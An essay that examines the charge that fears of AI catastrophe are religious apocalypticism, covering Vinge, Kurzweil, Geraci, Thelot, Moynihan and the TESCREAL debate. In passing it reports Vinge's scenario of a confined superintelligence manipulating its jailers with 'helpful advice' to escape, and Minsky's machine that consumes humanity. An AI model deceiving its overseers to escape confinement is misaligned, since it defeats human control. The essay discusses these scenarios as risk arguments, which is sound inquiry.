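# The claim that fear of AI catastrophe is religious apocalypticism

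## What the charge of religion says and where it came from

Critics of the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity have long compared it to religion. On their account, people who expect a superhuman machine to end human history are retelling the story of Judgment Day with a computer in God's place. Novelists, journalists, scholars of religion, a venture capitalist and Catholic writers have all made the comparison, but they mean different things by it. Some only point out a likeness. Others claim that hopes and fears about AI grew out of Christian ones. The boldest conclude that the fear is a matter of faith and deserves no weight in policy.

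### The vocabulary

Apocalypticism is the belief that the present world will soon end and be replaced by a transformed one, as in the Book of Revelation. Many Jews held this belief at the beginning of the Common Era, as did the first Christians, who expected all the dead to be resurrected within a few decades. Eschatology is a broader term for any teaching about death, judgment and the final fate of humanity. For example, the belief that God will judge each soul after death while the world carries on is eschatological but not apocalyptic.

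The technological terms are newer and looser. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a hypothetical or emerging AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. The singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and weak intelligence. Some transhumanists hope for mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the singularity, combines several of these ideas. In a definition quoted in Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*, he predicts "a rupture in the fabric of human history"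 whose results include "immortal software-based humans".

People in the dispute often use the informal labels "doomer," for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe, and "accelerationist," for someone who wants companies to build AI as fast as they can.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

Many American evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, when Jesus will come without warning and take the faithful up to meet him in the air, leaving everyone else behind. Hal Lindsey, who popularised the belief in a best-selling book of 1970, promised the faithful new bodies immune to ageing and pain. After the Rapture he expected seven years that would end in war and chaos, then a thousand years of Christ's rule on earth, and finally a new heaven and a new earth. Jesus had said that one generation would see all these things. Lindsey took this to be the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948,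 and he expected them within about forty years of that date.

Most writers credit the joke about nerds to the Scottish science-fiction novelist Ken MacLeod. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, Pawel Frelik names MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) as its first use. The novel's wording differs slightly from the version that caught on. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, a character says "the Rapture for nerds", and Shalizi's review of the book, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, has the same words.

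MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with readers, the novelist Charles Stross reported that MacLeod said he had acquired it "elsewhere", but Stross could not remember where. Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, a 1990s circle of libertarian transhumanists, jokingly called the coming changes "the technorapture". That report came a year after MacLeod's novel, so it doesn't establish who made the joke first, but it does show that the joke's targets told a version of it themselves. The safest conclusion is that MacLeod put the phrase into circulation and that its inventor is unknown.

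MacLeod told Winter (2014), in *Turbulent Years Ahead*, that the Extropians also inspired the novel's posthumans, the Outwarders, because some Extropians openly wanted godlike power and would have cared nothing for humanity. He added that if such beings ever came to exist, people should "do unto them before they do unto us". The character who mocks the Outwarders belongs to the force that defends humanity against them. She finds the dream of a machine heaven ridiculous but also thinks the machines are deadly, and the two opinions are compatible.

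Outside fiction, people applied the joke to a forecast by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote novels. Vinge recalled in an interview in Lightspeed that he had first used "singularity" in this sense at an AI conference in 1982. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also drew on an argument that I. J. Good had made in the 1960s. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work will design better machines than people can. Those machines will design still better ones, and human understanding will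 fall behind.

Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, thought it might not be the most frightening one, and promised no rescue. He doubted that people could keep such a machine confined, because one that thought a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, the computers of his day could fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Then hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start.

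Kurzweil's version was more optimistic, and the jibe fitted it better. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dated the singularity to 2045 and expected people to become immortal. Three years later the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the singularity, which included Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture*. Zorpette began with the age-old wish to escape death, described uploaded minds moving from one mechanical body to the next, and said this was why people spoke of "the rapture of the geeks". In a passage excerpted in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". By 2010, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he was writing of a "cult". Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, observed that people who predict a utopia always expect it to arrive before they die. Vinge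 heard the comparison with religion often enough to warn other popularisers that journalists and friends would make it.

The novelists who made the phrase famous were less sure that it fit. In *When the Singularity Is No Longer a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow (2005) could not decide whether the belief system was spiritual or technological. In the copy hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he wrote that it had "all the trappings of spirituality", with its promise that those who live rightly will shed their flesh at a moment of Rapture and their consciousness will ascend.

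In 2012 Doctorow and Stross published *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel about Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who dislikes technology and has stayed on Earth while most of humanity, including his parents, has left for "the cloud". He ends up testifying before a galactic tribunal that may wipe out everyone who still has a body. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "a kind of measured ambivalence", although the title sounds contemptuous, and Stross said that if the Rapture of the nerds happened tomorrow he would find it "kind of cool". In an interview with Danaylov (2012), *Cory Doctorow on AI*, Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse". The academic article *There and Back Again* counts earlier novels by both men among the books that encourage belief in salvation by uploading.

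### From mocking hope to mocking fear

Until then, writers had mainly used the joke to mock the hope that machines would save people from death. Later writers used it to mock the fear that machines would kill people. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, did so in a 2016 talk. In 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell described the history of the two camps as a religious schism in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for The Economist. He wrote that Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, both started from Vinge's ideas, but Kurzweil expected immortality while Yudkowsky feared a day of judgment. Farrell also compared the debates among Yudkowsky's followers about godlike intelligences to medieval philosophers' debates about angels.

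Farrell described the accelerationists as religious too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had complained in June 2023 of an AI-risk "cult", and Farrell pointed out that Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" repeats "we believe" 113 times. It is consistent to call both camps religious, since both may be wrong, but a label that fits both doesn't help a reader choose between their forecasts.

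When their target changed from hope for the singularity to fear of AI catastrophe, the critics also lost the easiest part of their argument. Kelly, Zorpette and Horgan could explain belief in the singularity as wishful thinking by people who longed to escape death. Hardly anyone wants a machine to kill them, so a critic who calls the fear religious needs some other motive to explain it, perhaps the appeal of living at the decisive moment or of belonging to the few who see it coming.

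### Resemblance, descent and dismissal

People who call the fear religious may be making any of three claims. The claim of resemblance is that the AI forecast has the same narrative structure as the Book of Revelation. The claim of descent is that AI forecasters inherited their expectation of an end from Christianity, whether or not they know it. The claim of dismissal is that the fear is therefore not credible.

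The claim of resemblance is the easiest to support. *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, an article in the religious magazine First Things, describes both as coming at a specific moment, defeating death, opening an age of harmony and giving people immortal bodies. It also compares the lion lying down with the lamb to the transhumanist idea of raising animals to moral agency. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011), Singularity Utopia, a believer writing under a pen name, answered such comparisons by pointing out that a cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that the singularity is a religion, but it doesn't refute the resemblance, because the cheetah and the car do have something in common.

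Two ideas can be alike without one coming from the other. Lindsey saw such a close match between nuclear weapons and the fire and brimstone of ancient prophecy that he thought the prophecy described them. But physicists did not get the bomb from scripture, and the resemblance is no reason to doubt that the bomb works.

A person can trace these ideas to religion without dismissing them. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, traces transhumanism to ancient wishes to transform human life. Before the Enlightenment, he writes, people expressed these wishes only through magical medicine, spiritual practices and religious millennialism, the expectation of a coming age of perfection. Hughes is a transhumanist himself and tells this history without embarrassment. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued for this descent at greater length.

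In *dude you broke the future* (2018), Stross, a vehement atheist, dismissed the singularity because it resembled a religion: "If it looks like a religion it's probably a religion." He added that he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming any time soon. If this second reason is right, it counts against the forecast even if no religion had ever predicted an end of the world. But it is a judgment about technology in January 2018, and later machines could overturn it.

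### Who makes the charge in 2026

The comparison has lately moved from science fiction into arguments about policy. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, a September essay for Tech Policy Press, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) warns of a "cult of AI" among the billionaires who fund the industry. She prefers plain names for their outlook, including "the ideology of technological salvation", which she takes from the astrophysicist Adam Becker. She argues that the believers are staking trillions of dollars on these ideas and using their power to weaken democratic institutions. She also objects that politicians and journalists treat AI's power to transform the world, for good or ill, as settled fact.

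But the resemblance to God depends partly on how she defines AGI. She describes it, together with superintelligence, as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Most definitions of AGI require only that a system do intellectual work about as well as people. A machine that met them would look much less like God, and it could be dangerous without being conscious or all-knowing.

Eric Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, published in the Catholic Crisis Magazine in October, reached a similar conclusion from a religious standpoint. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism. Sammons calls it a religion and "an ape of Catholicism". He argues that most of its leading adherents are materialists who expect no afterlife, so they want to build heaven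 on earth and look to technology as the saviour. He thinks this explains why the heads of AI companies race to build machines that they say could end the world. Maréchal's readers will take "cult" to mean belief without evidence, but Sammons is religious himself and objects to TESCREAL because he thinks it is a false religion.

Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also from October 2026, makes a charge that people easily confuse with these. Ball was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who said his employers were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable".

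Ball's answer is about who tells the story and who benefits from it. He argues that the industry has set the terms of debate, drawing on old tales of intelligent machines and on a myth of genius inventors whose creations no one else can understand. He does not accuse everyone in the industry of lying, because he thinks they have come to believe the myth. But his argument would apply equally to a fear with no religious form or origins, and testing it requires evidence about money, influence and press coverage, not the Book of Revelation. The timing also weakens it somewhat, since Vinge raised the possibility of extinction in 1993, decades before Anthropic or its rivals had a chatbot to sell.

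## Robert Geraci's comparison of AI futurism with Jewish and Christian apocalypses

Robert Geraci, who teaches religion at Knox College in Illinois, began studying artificial intelligence largely by chance. He planned to write his doctoral dissertation on religion, science and art, and chose robotics as the science because he thought robots were cool. He then found roboticists writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead. "The dissertation is writing itself at this point," he said of his reaction in *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness.

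Geraci set out the comparison in a journal article, *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), and expanded it into a book with the same main title (2010). He developed it further in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), a paper for Zygon, a journal of religion and science. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean popular writing that promises salvation through intelligent machines and mind uploading.

### The ancient pattern and its modern counterpart

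Geraci's ancient sources include 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In these texts, good people suffer because evil forces have power over the world. God will soon defeat those forces and found a new kingdom free of evil. Sinful human beings can't live there as they are, so God will give them glorified, angelic bodies. The outcome is certain because God has already planned it.

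Geraci finds the same sequence in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by Ray Kurzweil.

Both men see the body as the trouble with the present world, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thought the worst thing about a person's death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

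Their new kingdom is cyberspace. Moravec expected people to pass first through a "comfortable tribalism", much like life in the Garden of Eden, and then to upload their minds and live forever. Revelation also has two stages, Christ's thousand-year reign and then the new creation. Both men thought intelligence would eventually spread through the cosmos and turn it into one enormous thinking computer.

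In Geraci's comparison, machines correspond to the glorified bodies of the apocalypses. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern in a brain, so a computer that reproduced the pattern would reproduce the person. Uploaded minds would live in robots at first, but later they could live in virtual environments, where, Kurzweil wrote, "a virtual body will do just fine". The dead could also be resurrected, because a powerful enough computer could simulate them so closely that, on this theory of identity, the copies would be as good as the originals.

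In Geraci's comparison, evolution replaces God as the guarantee of the outcome. Moravec relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one case of a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. Geraci told the news agency AP (2025) that "we're gonna slide out God and slide in" a cosmic law of science. Vernor Vinge fits this part of the pattern badly, since he explained how his forecast of a singularity might fail.

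Some of the supporting authors also depart from the pattern. Kevin Warwick expected people to become cyborgs, adding computers to their brains but keeping their bodies. David Levy never made clear whether people would upload themselves or merge with machines, although Geraci detects sympathy for Moravec and Kurzweil in Levy's work. The comparison therefore rests mostly on Moravec and Kurzweil, who are not independent evidence for it because Kurzweil took many of his ideas from Moravec.

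### Did the pattern come from Christianity?

Geraci argues that AI futurism both resembles and descends from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. In the Zygon paper he calls its beliefs the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalypticism, though he grants that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. Almost all the writers he discusses reject the Christian God, but he argues that Christianity so pervades American public life that unbelievers absorb it too.

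Geraci also thinks that Moravec and Kurzweil knowingly drew on religion. Moravec filled *Robot* with biblical allusions. Kurzweil has spoken to Unitarian Universalist groups and called his work a "spiritual quest", and when AP asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes. This is good evidence that the two men used religious language on purpose, but weaker evidence that they got their ideas from religion. Geraci himself says that such authors use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority, which a writer can do even if his ideas came from somewhere else.

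Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, adds an explanation from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. On their account, everyone wants health and happiness, and most people don't want to die, but no human being can provide these things, so people invented gods who could. When people lose confidence in the gods, they look for another source, and in the twentieth century science seemed a promising one. Geraci warns that nobody can prove this theory and that it may be "wildly inaccurate".

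If the theory is right, it weakens the case that AI futurism descends from religious apocalypticism. A universal wish not to die could produce both the idea of resurrection and the idea of uploading minds, and the two would look alike even if no roboticist had heard of Revelation. The wish would not explain finer details such as the two-stage paradise, so a case for Christian influence would have to rest on those.

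If Christianity shaped how Americans imagine intelligent machines, people in a country with other religions, such as Japan, should imagine them differently, and Geraci found that they did. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, though he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would become conscious. In 1928 some Japanese people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for the celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession. When industrial robots arrived, Shinto priests performed rituals in the factories, and people accepted the robots as part of the existing world without expecting them to provide an escape from it.

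Still, Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. By 2024 Geraci had qualified the comparison. He wrote that Japan's standing as a "robot nation" came from great labour by policymakers, scientists and industry, although the country's religious history seems to have helped.

### How far the ideas had spread

Geraci wanted to show that Apocalyptic AI mattered outside a handful of books, but he found mixed evidence when he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Older faculty members knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*, while quite a few graduate students had come across the ideas in science fiction. Moravec had retired and declined to talk, saying he was "too busy making it happen". Even at Moravec's old institute, engineers could build robots without thinking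 much about immortality, and Geraci accepts that Western robotics does not depend on the idea.

Geraci also ran a survey, which the website robots.net and others promoted. It indicated that 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. But people who volunteer for a survey about robots probably read more about robots than other hobbyists, and people can read Kurzweil without believing him.

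AI futurism has left more concrete traces in Washington. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored conferences at which many participants openly hoped for mind uploading or something close to it. The sociologist Bainbridge, one of the organisers, directed a programme at the foundation and helped to found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make uploading possible. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of the nanotechnology act of 2003, and the final text included worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines. Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report.

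Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. The advocacy may have helped, but legislators also had more ordinary reasons to want new materials and industries, and Geraci doesn't separate their influence from that of the advocacy.

Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened at a NASA research park in California with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. Its courses covered medicine, energy and finance as well as AI, so students may have enrolled for reasons other than a wish to live forever.

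Geraci even counts IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report as proof of influence, though most of its contributors thought the singularity was a long way off or impossible. By that standard, hostile coverage counts as much as friendly coverage. His evidence shows that many people, including some with power, had come across these ideas, but it is a much poorer guide to how many believed them.

In 2025 Geraci told AP that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere". One reason he gave is that the fantasy made little money twenty years earlier, but now Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. But he doubts that money explains everything. He thinks human beings are inherently religious, and that people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion may look to AI for transcendence.

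### What Geraci leaves open

Geraci thinks the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence what the public expects and what governments pay for. He does not use the comparison to argue that the forecasts are false, and in 2024 he wrote that he would "neither support nor reject" the old or the new forms of immortal salvation.

Geraci is not always so neutral. In the Zygon paper, he calls Apocalyptic AI an "authentic fake", a term from the historian of religions David Chidester, which Geraci explains as a fraudulent set of practices that nevertheless has real religious effects, such as building communities and giving people a sense of transcendence. On the podcast, he said he was undecided about superintelligence and not convinced it was coming. He was more skeptical of Moravec's economic assumption that everyone would own shares in the robot companies, because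 he couldn't see why the owners would hand them over.

Geraci classes transhumanism as a religion by using another of Chidester's ideas, a definition of religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition is very broad. Animal rights campaigners negotiate the line between humans and other animals, and a critic who insists that a chatbot is not a person is doing something similar with machines. Geraci notes that scholars have applied labels such as "implicit religion" and "authentic fakery" to professional sports and to Coca-Cola's branding. If religion is defined that broadly, readers learn very little about transhumanism from hearing it called one. The same objection applies to Émile Torres, who calls transhumanism a secular religion. But it doesn't apply to the comparison with ancient apocalypses, which depends on particular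 promises in particular books and not on how religion is defined.

### Does the pattern fit predictions of doom?

Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that Moravec and Kurzweil offered a "profoundly hopeful story". Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalypses at the University of Naples L'Orientale, told AP that those were hopeful too. Geraci's early work examined hopeful predictions about AI, so a critic who cites it against people who fear extinction is applying it to a different subject.

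In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing, suggests that Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk are together a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people dominant. He also objects that Geraci, in writing of "our" religious concerns, treats the concerns of a mostly white, male and Western circle as everyone's. That objection is fair, but the make-up of the circle cannot show what its members fear or whether their fear is justified.

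In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot tries to fit the apocalyptic pattern more directly to fears of AI catastrophe. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages and finds an AI version of each.

| Stage | In apocalyptic stories generally | In Thelot's AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The present world is bad and people are discontented | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
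| Prophecy | Someone foretells an upheaval and urges people to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Suffering and collapse leave only the worthy | People lose their jobs and society is in turmoil |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence without human values could end humanity |
| Intervention | God, or a late breakthrough, saves humanity | A researcher solves the alignment problem, that of giving AI the right goals |
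| Utopia | A perfect age begins | Superintelligence brings abundance and digital immortality |

The likeness is real, but Thelot gets all six stages by combining two different stories. The flawed body, the promise of escape from it and the digital paradise come from the story told by optimists such as Kurzweil. The doomers' scenario, as she summarises it, ends with the machine destroying everyone.

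She also writes that in both the Christian and the AI story, a coming cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Her fifth stage contradicts this, because paradise arrives without the cataclysm if a researcher solves the alignment problem in time.

Her template is also too loose to distinguish religious fears from fears about physical objects. One of her examples of an intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid.

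The historian Thomas Moynihan thinks apocalypse and extinction are entirely different ideas. His article *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), adapted from his book *X-Risk*, argues that the end of the world in ancient myth always has a moral point, and that something of value survives it in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. Salon (2023) similarly describes the Christian expectation as "not termination but transformation". Extinction means that humanity disappears for good and the universe carries on regardless. Apocalypse gives history a meaning, whereas Moynihan calls extinction "the ending of sense", as quoted in the magazine Kinfolk.

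In *X-Risk*, Moynihan argues that people took centuries to arrive at the idea that humanity could die out while the rest of nature goes on. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing but thought that time would restore whatever was lost. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, many educated people assumed that other planets were full of creatures like us. Moynihan credits Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) with the first proper depiction of a catastrophe that ends humanity but not nature. He therefore rejects the view that existential risk is religious prophecy in secular form.

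Moynihan's own timeline includes some religious sources for the idea of extinction. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali worked out how to reason about possibilities that nobody had ever experienced, and Christian thinkers such as William of Ockham imagined worlds without human minds, though they believed God would never make one. These thinkers contributed a way of reasoning rather than a story about the end. Moynihan's distinction also concerns what people predict, not why they predict it, so a person might fear a meaningless extinction out of motives that a medieval preacher would recognise.

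Most warnings about AI describe extinction in Moynihan's sense. In one of his examples, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested in 2000 that a machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn all the matter in the solar system, including people, into computing equipment. The machine would kill careful and reckless people alike, without hating them or judging them guilty. Thelot casts superintelligence as the Antichrist, an enemy of God, but Minsky's machine is only trying to solve a mathematical problem.

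A kind of judgment does appear, though only marginally, in talk of AI catastrophe. The physicist Max Tegmark told AP that in old stories "when we humans start playing gods, it ends badly", which makes disaster sound like a punishment for pride. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user of the rationality forum LessWrong posted in 2010, is closer to religious judgment. In it, a future superintelligence punishes those who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. But this threat gives people a reason to build the machine, which is what doomers want to stop.

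The AI warnings also have no elect, in the sense of a group whom faith will save. Believers die with everyone else, whereas in Hal Lindsey's version of the Rapture they escape the disaster. Thelot asks who will be able to afford uploading or a place on another planet, which is a good question for the optimists. People who warn of AI sometimes give themselves a special role as the few who understand, and Tegmark accuses the heads of four AI companies of something similar. He says each preaches that the technology is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". But these are would-be saviours who do not expect to be saved while others perish.

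The clearest difference is whether anyone can prevent the end. Geoffrey Hinton told AP that he speaks out so that the public will press politicians to act. Tegmark helped to organise a 2023 open letter, with more than 33,000 signatures, that called for an immediate pause in training powerful AI. Such a letter would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Religious prophets also call for action, but in an apocalypse the judgment comes regardless, and repentance changes only which side of it a person ends up on. The Book of Jonah is a better parallel because it is a prophetic warning rather than an apocalypse. Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the city repents and God spares it. A doomer who thought that nothing could now be done would be closer to Revelation on this point, but would not expect its happy ending.

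Both still involve an event of vast scale and the belief that it may come soon. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project partly because human-level AI "always seems to be in the future", a likeness that would end if human-level AI were built.

The better world is the hardest element to compare, because many people both hope for it and fear catastrophe. In the warnings, utopia and extinction are alternatives, whereas in Revelation the disaster leads to the new world. But Geraci's 2026 book, *Futureproofing Humanity*, describes futurists who claim that only extraordinary investment in technology can save humanity from extinction, and who hope it will also make people immortal and take them to distant stars. These futurists come much closer to the ancient pattern than Hinton does. The writers of the apocalypses longed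 for the present world to end, but Hinton wants politicians to prevent that.

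## Gebru and Torres on the TESCREAL ideologies, and their critics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that people who fear superhuman AI and people who want it belong to the same movement. Gebru studies how AI harms marginalised groups, and Torres spent years in the movement before turning against it.

The article began with Gebru's interest in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Torres, she recalled that she wanted to trace its influence on the effort to build AGI but kept having to stop and explain who belonged to which group. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had taken part in the Extropian movement, founded an institute that shared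 offices with the main effective altruist organisation, and helped start longtermism. Torres proposed the acronym so they could stop listing seven names each time.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, committed to perpetual progress and self-transformation |
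| Singularitarianism | The singularity is coming and will help to bring about utopia |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason and decide better, an aim of the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can |
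| Longtermism | The effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously |

Torres and Brennan also define longtermism differently. Torres says that, for longtermists, the value of an action depends almost entirely on its far-future effects. Brennan, in the Asterisk magazine essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, says only that longtermists count those effects among the most important considerations in ethics. Buying malaria nets for people alive today is easy to justify under Brennan's definition but harder under Torres's.

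Gebru and Torres ask, "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" Jaiswal (2025), who summarizes their article under the same main title, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They found that four things unite the bundle: common roots and overlapping communities, an eschatology, discriminatory attitudes, and great wealth and influence. They name billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, and estimate that such supporters have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

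Sources of this kind can show what powerful people believed and what they paid for, but can't easily show how much of the race those beliefs explain. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits, and claims only that the ideologies matter as much. This claim is more persuasive for the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, when AGI was a fringe ambition, than for what came later. By October 2025 Torres was citing an estimate that the race would cost $1.5 trillion that year. With so much money at stake, companies might keep racing even if nobody in them believed in a posthuman future.

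### "Two sides of the same coin"

Torres argued in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023) that the fear of AI catastrophe grew out of TESCREALists' hopes for AGI. In this account, they hope that technology will bring abundance, immortality and a civilisation of trillions of people among the stars, and they see superintelligent AGI as the most direct way to achieve this. As AGI seemed to come closer, some of them began to worry that it would kill everyone and destroy that future too. Doomers think this is likely, accelerationists think it is unlikely, and groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause, fall somewhere in between.

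Yudkowsky fits this account well. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which urges governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a 2024 report that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Torres quotes the report in a Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, and accuses the two men of hiding this hope from their readers. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, though Yudkowsky added that nobody faces that choice.

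The shared hope changes what some doomers mean by a catastrophe. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, also from June 2023, Torres points out that an "existential risk" need not involve anyone's death, because the term also covers the loss of humanity's potential. If that potential includes posthumans in space, a permanent ban on superintelligence could save everyone alive and still count as an existential catastrophe. A reader who finds the posthuman future repellent can disregard that loss and still worry about extinction.

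Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, are harder to fit into the TESCREAL bundle. Gebru said in the 2023 conversation that neither had belonged to it, and Torres recalled that the movement had once struggled to interest them in superintelligence. Gebru said that Bengio talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She took this as a sign of a secular religion and wondered whether scientists wanted to feel important. But her story fits equally well with Bengio having changed his mind because he heard a good argument.

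Gebru's account of Musk is also hard to reconcile with the idea that his fear of AI is a faith. She thinks he predicts an apocalypse whenever he can't control the leading company, and then starts a rival. She cites his alarm after Google bought DeepMind, before the founding of OpenAI, and his signature on the 2023 pause letter, before the announcement of his company xAI. If she is right, his warnings are a business tactic, and he need not believe them.

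Brennan accepts that doomers and accelerationists have much in common. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows that a shared worldview leaves major questions open, since parties that agree about elections can still disagree about whether to go to war. Torres says that doomers and accelerationists differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and that is the question a government would most need answered.

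### The sums behind longtermism

Torres thinks longtermism makes the movement dangerous as well as odd, because it could make almost any sacrifice in the present seem justified. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. By comparison, 1.3 billion people live in severe poverty now. On Bostrom's estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth 10^40 lives on average, far more than the number of people alive today.

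Torres objects that the same arithmetic would justify absurdities. If someone warned you that your next sneeze would destroy the universe, it would imply that you should never sneeze again, however silly the warning, because the stakes would be so high. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over five dollars.

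Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers regard Pascal's mugging as a paradox to solve, not as advice, and that people who worry about AI don't think the danger is minuscule. Estimates cited by Torres support the second point. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Canadian Journal of Bioethics, 2025), Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in ten for an AI catastrophe within a century, and Yudkowsky's of more than 95 per cent. Both estimates may be badly wrong, but anyone who accepted even Ord's lower one would have reason to worry about the people alive now, without counting any digital descendants.

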